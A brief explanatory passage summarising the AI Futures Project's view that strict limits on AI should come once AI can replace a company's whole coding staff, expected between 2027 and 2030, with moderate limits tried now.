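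The AI Futures Project wants strict limits once AI can replace a company's whole coding staff, which its members expect to happen between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but they all support trying moderate ones now. If governments wait until everyone agrees that AI can replace a whole coding staff, companies may already have more dangerous AI.
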